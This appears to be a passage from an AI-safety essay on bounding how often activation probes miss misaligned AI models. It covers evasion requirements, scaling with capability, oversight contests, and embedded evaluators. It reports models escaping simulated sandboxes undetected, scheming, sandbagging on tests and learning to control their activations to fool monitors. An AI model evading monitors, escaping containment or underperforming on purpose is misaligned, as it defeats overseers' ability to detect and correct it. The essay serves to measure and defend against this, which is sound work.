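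The same approach can help determine whether a model that passes is safe, which is what a developer ultimately cares about. Manski's *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* uses it to bound the probability that someone with a negative medical test has been ill. Suppose colleagues at a developer put the prior probability of misalignment anywhere from 5% to 20%. If the monitor has a miss rate of at most 14.4% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the probability that a model it doesn't flag is misaligned is at most 0.8% with the 5% prior and at most 3.5% with the 20% prior.

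### Is this false precision?

One objection is that the probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 are guesses, and that putting them into a formula makes the result look scientific without making it more reliable. Bishop and colleagues (2011) acknowledge that experts are very poor at estimating extreme probabilities. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski argues that researchers shouldn't make a general practice of reporting exact predictions. A bound of 14.4% could suggest more certainty than its inputs justify, especially if someone quotes it without them.

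Without the independence assumption, the bound depends mainly on the guess for the probability of activation control. Doubling that probability from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the bound from 14.4% to 24%, while halving the limit on β₀ lowers it only to about 12%. Lowering the probability of awareness from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves the bound at 14.4%, and so does raising the probability of knowledge from 0.3 to 0.8. People who disagree about the bound can therefore look for better evidence on activation control instead of arguing about whether models read papers on probes.

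A developer who leaves out the numbers still makes assumptions about them. Reporting that a monitor "catches 95% of deception", and treating this as the figure for a misaligned model, in effect sets q to zero. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue for quantifying confidence in safety claims. The aviation example shows why, since an unrecorded doubt of 1% can outweigh everything in the calculation.

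The objection is right about presentation, though. The decimals are useful for checking the arithmetic, but a developer should report the result as "up to about 15%" and list the inputs beside it. If nobody can defend a limit below 1 on the probability of control, the bound has to come from the limits on awareness or knowledge instead. If nobody can limit those either, the bound is 100%.

### Comparing the bound with a risk tolerance

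Suppose the developer will release a model only if the probability that it is misaligned, given that the monitor stays silent, is at most 1%. With a prior of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%, Bayes' rule allows a miss rate of up to 9%. If the three requirements for evasion are assumed to be independent, the bound on the miss rate is 7.4% and the model passes, but without that assumption the bound is 14.4% and the model fails. The release decision therefore depends on whether independence is assumed, an assumption the monitor's test results can't support.

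The developer can also work backwards to find how small q would have to be. If β* is the highest acceptable miss rate, then

q ≤ (β* − β₀) / (1 − β₀).

With β* at 9% and β₀ at 4.9%, q can be at most 4.3%. Even if the monitor caught every model that wasn't evading it, q could be at most 9%. A developer who can't get q below 10% should therefore stop running baseline tests and either gather evidence about evasion or add another safeguard.

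British regulators had to make a similar comparison in the early 1990s, when licensing the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, the software that shuts down the reactor was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could be trusted more than the original plan had assumed. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, and later testing supported the weaker claim.

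The review at Sizewell relaxed the requirement after the evidence had fallen short. An AI developer could do the same by relying less on the monitor and more on other safeguards, such as limits on what the model can access. Relaxing a requirement this way is acceptable only if the other safeguards make up the difference. A developer who decides what miss rate to tolerate before seeing the bound will find it harder to raise that rate later for convenience.

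The developer should publish a table of miss rates for different kinds of misaligned model, rather than a single miss rate. For the worked example, with the 60 tests spread evenly over ten situations, the table would look like this.

| What the misaligned model does | Upper limit on the miss rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves across situations much as the test cases did | 4.9% | No misses in 60 tests |
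| Misbehaves only in the monitor's weakest situation | 39% | No misses in six tests of each situation |
| Changes its activations to evade the monitor | 100% | None |

Readers can then apply their own probabilities. A reader who thinks 30% of misaligned models would evade the monitor, and the rest would behave like the test cases, gets a bound of about 33% on the miss rate.

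## How does the bound weaken as models become more capable?

A bound that a developer works out for one model may not hold for the next, because greater capability can move it in either direction. Lies may become easier to detect in the activations, which would lower the baseline miss rate β₀, but models may also get better at evading the monitor, which would raise the evasion probability q.

Let both depend on capability, c, and let a prime mark the change per unit of capability. The bound is

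B = (1 − q)β₀ + q,

and it changes at the rate

B′ = q′(1 − β₀) + (1 − q)β₀′.

If β₀ is falling, β₀′ is negative, and the bound rises whenever

q′(1 − β₀) > (1 − q)|β₀′|.

The left side is the loss from models that begin to evade the monitor. It includes the factor 1 − β₀ because the monitor would have missed some of those models anyway. The right side is the gain from clearer signals, which help only with the models that don't evade.

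The table works this out for three invented levels of capability.

| Capability | β₀ | q | Bound | Share of the bound due to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10% | 1% | 10.9% | 9% |
| Middle | 5% | 5% | 9.8% | 51% |
| Higher | 3% | 20% | 22.4% | 89% |

Between the lower and middle levels, β₀ falls by five points and q rises by four, so the bound falls slightly. Between the middle and upper levels, q rises by 15 points while β₀ falls by only two, and the bound more than doubles. A developer who measured only β₀ would see it fall from 10% to 3% and conclude the monitor was improving throughout.

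With a 10% prior probability of misalignment and a 1% false-positive rate, the probability that an unflagged model is misaligned is at most 1.2%, 1.1% and 2.5% at the three levels. If the developer has more reason to suspect the most capable model and uses a 20% prior for it, its bound rises to 5.4%.

The bound can start to rise while q is still small. If β₀ halves each time q doubles, the bound is lowest when q equals β₀. If β₀ halves only once for every three doublings of q, the bound starts to rise when q is about a third of β₀. If β₀ is 5% at that point, q is less than 2%, which would be very hard to detect.

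### What researchers know about each curve

Most of the evidence on β₀ comes from instructed lies and sabotage. On these, detectors generally do better with more capable models, although the improvement levels off among the largest. Nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for lies that a model has learned through training.

β₀ could also rise. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* describes tests of probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When the researchers filtered out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.38.

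Models may soon produce less of this text, because they can do more without writing it. 凤凰网 reports that AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40. If a model can plan a lie without writing anything down, a probe that relies on text has less evidence to use. The plan would still affect the activations, so a better probe might find it.

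AISI's sandbagging probes did worse on a larger model and a harder task. Bloom and Cooney report that text-only detectors also did worse, so the drop may have little to do with activations.

No study has measured q across capability levels, so we can only infer how it changes by looking at the three requirements for evasion. Models have become more aware of being tested, but activation control did not rise with capability in the 25-model benchmark. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* predicts that more capable models will be better at concealing this awareness, in which case measured awareness could fall while actual awareness rises.

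How much q rises when one requirement becomes more common depends on how common the others are. In the earlier example with independent requirements, where 90% of misaligned models suspect monitoring and 30% know enough, raising the share with activation control from 10% to 20% adds 2.7 points to q. If every model already suspects monitoring and knows enough, the same rise adds 10 points. Growing awareness may therefore raise q only slightly at first, but it makes any later gain in control raise q more.

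The closest thing to a measured curve comes from a monitor that reads actions rather than activations. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused, which makes sense here because a misaligned model might not refuse. A newer model, codenamed DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, so the rate did not rise with every new model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

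These percentages can't substitute for q, because a model can choose its actions much more freely than its activations. But they show that one kind of monitor can miss three times as often on a new model as on its predecessors.

### Oversight as a contest

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when both the overseer and the model it oversees become more capable. A "Guard", which tries to detect or prevent misconduct, plays against a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it, in four contests: the party game Mafia, a debate in front of a judge, a search for hidden backdoors in computer code, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

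Each model received a separate skill rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are E_G for the Guard and E_H for the Houdini, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. In this scaling model, skill in a role stays flat until an AI is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general capability, and levels off when extra capability no longer helps.

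The result depends on which side's skill rises faster. Suppose both sides gain 400 points of general capability, which adds 200 points to the Guard's rating and 400 to the Houdini's. A Guard that used to win half its games would then win 24% of them. Comparing q′ with β₀′ is the same kind of comparison.

Guards gained more than Houdinis from general capability in Mafia, debate and the escape game, while Houdinis gained more in the backdoor game. However, the more capable Houdinis were only more likely to write backdoors that worked, and were no better at hiding the working ones. AISI's sandbox results could have a similar explanation, since a model might succeed more often because it has become better at escaping rather than at avoiding notice.

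Engels and colleagues also calculated how likely oversight is to succeed if developers use a trusted model to oversee a stronger one, then use that model to oversee a still stronger one. For a final model 400 general points above the first overseer, the estimated chance that every step succeeds ranged from 9.4% in the escape game to 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is high partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

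Unlike the Guards, a probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, so it may benefit as that model becomes more capable. The researchers also prompted the Houdinis to deceive, and they acknowledge that their games are much simpler than real oversight.

### Gradual change, sudden jumps and the choice of scale

The condition for a rising bound assumes that β₀ and q change gradually. The evidence on whether awareness changes gradually is mixed. Across four Claude models, Anthropic's measure of how often awareness of a test influenced a model's choices rose by one to seven points from one model to the next. But when peralice told models that a benchmark was measuring their behaviour, Fable 5.2 cheated far less, while Fable 5.1 hardly changed. Only four days before finding this effect in Fable 5.2, peralice had written that current models did not react in this way.

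Anthropic's measure can hide gradual change. cheema explains that Anthropic scores each transcript from 1 to 10 and reports the share that score at least 6. If typical scores rose from 2 to 5, the reported share wouldn't change, and a further small rise could then look like a jump.

A gradual gain in a skill can also produce a sudden gain in a model's ability to complete long tasks that depend on it. Suppose an agent has to hide its intentions through 50 actions, and its chance of success on each action is independent of the others. If it succeeds 90% of the time on each action, it gets through all 50 about 0.5% of the time. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it gets through about 61% of the time. Measuring success on single actions would give the developer earlier warning than waiting for a complete undetected run.

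How gradual a change looks also depends on the capability scale. Stretching part of the scale multiplies q′ and β₀′ by the same factor, so it can make a sudden change look gradual but can't change whether the bound is rising. A scale that ranks the models in a different order can also change the direction of the curves. Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They suspect that some departures from their predicted curve arose because those ratings partly reflect what people like.

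"More capable" can also mean several things. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* separately examined the effects of model size, reinforcement learning and the amount of computation a model uses to answer, though for monitors that read written reasoning rather than activations. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, while more reinforcement learning made no material difference in the models tested. A single capability scale would hide this difference. For q, it is probably most useful to measure awareness, knowledge of the monitor and activation control directly, because a model could gain any of these without much change in its general benchmark scores.

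### Showing that a model lacks a necessary ability

A developer may be able to put an upper limit on q without measuring it, by showing that a model can't do something evasion requires. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues apply this reasoning to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers don't endorse. They argue that a model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm by scheming, so evidence that it lacks either one is enough to argue that it can't cause such harm.

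Their suite has five stealth tests and 11 situational awareness tests. In one stealth test, an assistant must make its user miss a meeting and hide the evidence. In one awareness test, an agent must notice that its settings are blocking its task and change them. The argument no longer applies once a model passes at least four stealth tests and at least nine awareness tests. The researchers admit that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

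Among models available in 2025, the best results were passes on two stealth tests and three awareness tests. Even related models could score very differently. On the missed-meeting task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 65, while the best humans averaged 76. Late-2026 models do much better on related tests, as AISI's sandbox results show, and Mythos 5.2 usually considers that it might be in an evaluation. Those tests don't give scores on the original suite, but they are reason enough not to apply the 2025 conclusion to newer models.

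The same approach can limit q, because q can't exceed the probability of its least likely requirement. For a frontier model that may know about probes, activation control is the most promising requirement to rule out. A convincing test would give the model every advantage, including an explanation of the monitor, feedback on its score and time to practise. If the model still couldn't lower its score, it would be unlikely to do so with less help.

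Evidence that a model has only partial control over its monitor scores would also help, because it would replace the assumption that the monitor misses every model that tries to evade it. Suppose tests showed that a model could lower its scores by at most half a standard deviation, and that scores for misaligned models follow a bell curve. A monitor with a baseline miss rate of 5% would then miss at most about 12.6% of misaligned models, even if all of them tried to evade it. If the limit were one standard deviation, it would miss at most about 26%.

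Failure on a test is weaker evidence of inability if the model has a reason to fail. Phuong and colleagues did nothing to counter deliberate underperformance. A developer could address this by fine-tuning a copy of the model to lower the monitor's score, then deleting the copy. If even the copy failed, that would be good evidence that the original can't lower the score. If the copy succeeded, the original might already have had the ability, or the copy might have learned it during fine-tuning.

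Several models never succeeded at the missed-meeting task in 50 attempts, but with so few attempts, the 95% intervals for their success rates still extend to about 7%.

### Can monitors keep pace?

Monitors can improve as models become more capable. Developers can fit a new probe to each model, so the probe can use any clearer signals in the new activations. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* contrasts this use of a model's own representations with the structural limits of monitors that have access only to its outputs. More capable models could also help researchers write more varied and realistic training examples for probes.

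Some tools for reading activations become more capable along with the model they read. Anthropic's tool for translating activations into sentences, for example, is built from copies of the model under study. But a copy may inherit the original's goals, which would make its reports harder to trust. A tool of that size also takes far more compute to run than a linear probe.

These improvements mainly lower β₀. At the highest level in the earlier table, reducing β₀ from 3% to zero would lower the bound only from 22.4% to 20%. To lower the bound further, the developer would need evidence that the improved monitor also catches models that try to evade it.

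Experts expect oversight to get harder overall. *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), by Taylor and colleagues at AISI, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and rates them for likelihood and severity. A rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The ratings are judgements and don't cover systems far beyond human ability.

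Taylor and colleagues consider white-box methods, which read a model's internals, a promising backstop but too immature to compensate for losses elsewhere. In their December 2026 follow-up, they found that some properties that make models easier to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected. Developers therefore can't count on activation monitors improving as text monitors decline.

A change in architecture could also break a monitor abruptly. Current systems store memories as text, but future ones might store them as lists of numbers or keep updating the model's weights between sessions. If the weights keep changing, the activations may drift from the ones the developer used to fit the probe. The probe would still produce a score, but its threshold might no longer be valid.

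If a model stored its memories and reasoning only as numbers, researchers would also have less text showing what it believed. They might then be unable to label its lies, and so unable to measure β₀, even if the monitor still worked. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text will become the norm.

### When does a bound expire?

The limit on q for a given acceptable miss rate β*, which is (β* − β₀) / (1 − β₀), also gives an expiry point. Let g be the fastest plausible rise in q per unit of capability. If the developer cautiously assumes that β₀ won't improve, the bound lasts for a capability gain of

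Δc = [(β* − β₀) / (1 − β₀) − q] / g.

At the middle level of the earlier example, β₀ and q are both 5%. If the acceptable miss rate is 15%, q can rise to about 10.5% before the bound exceeds that rate. If q could rise by 15 points before the next level, the bound would pass 15% a little over a third of the way to that level. This assumes that β₀ does not rise. A new kind of task could raise it, and the bound would then pass 15% sooner.

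Nobody can yet defend a value for g, and a sudden jump would make the calculation useless. It is more practical to apply a bound only to the model, monitor and conditions of use that the developer tested. When one of these changes, the developer should measure the affected parts again before relying on the bound.

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or further training of the current one | Everything |
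| New tools, longer tasks or different users | The baseline miss rate and false-positive rate in the new conditions |
| A new probe or threshold | Both error rates and the evidence about evasion |
| The monitor's verdicts influence training, or the model gains access to its files | Everything |
| A similar model turns out to have activation control | The evidence about evasion |

This is stricter than the rule Phuong and colleagues propose, which extends their argument to a tested model's "immediate successors". The contrast between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests that a difference of even one version can be too large for the argument to carry over.

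Repeating every test for every checkpoint would be expensive. A developer could run a small set of awareness and activation-control tests during training, then run the full set early if any result changed sharply. If the results didn't change, the developer still couldn't apply the existing bound to a new version, because the small set could miss a new form of evasion.

The first measurement also has to come before the company starts using the model internally. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) points out that some of the most serious risks may arise long before public release. A test of the final version would come too late for these risks.

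A time limit is also useful, because the developer may not notice every relevant change. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous outside assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. A quarterly limit could supplement the rule about changes but couldn't replace it, because a developer might update a model several times in three months.

### Independent tests inside developers

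A developer that wants to keep using a model has an incentive to decide that the model's bound hasn't expired. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check this without making the probe's weights public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that such evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) applied this approach to the monitors that watch AI agents inside AI companies. Its six proposed claims include that monitors cover all internal uses, that they would detect a rogue deployment inside the company, and that they are trusted. The proposal covers whether anyone would notice and disclose an incident, but not sandboxes or other ways to contain the damage.

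Monitor coverage can matter as much as the miss rate where monitors run. Suppose monitors cover 90% of internal use, misconduct is equally likely everywhere, and the upper bound on the miss rate in monitored use is 9.8%. The overall miss rate could then be as high as 10% + 0.9 × 9.8%, or about 18.8%. If a misaligned model could identify unmonitored uses and misbehaved only there, the overall miss rate could be 100%.

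The detection claim would be easier to test if it included a maximum miss rate and an expiry condition. No finite test can establish that monitors would detect every rogue deployment, but evaluators could check a claim that the miss rate is at most 15% for a particular model. They could examine the test cases, the assumptions about q and any changes since the last measurement. The trust claim matters most for monitors built from the developer's own models. It matters less for a linear probe, which has no goals of its own, although someone could still alter the probe's weights or threshold.

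Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a first trial, now under way, in which six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. To assess activation monitors, evaluators would need at least the model's activations, the monitor's settings and a record of its flags, including for new versions that appear after the first round of tests.
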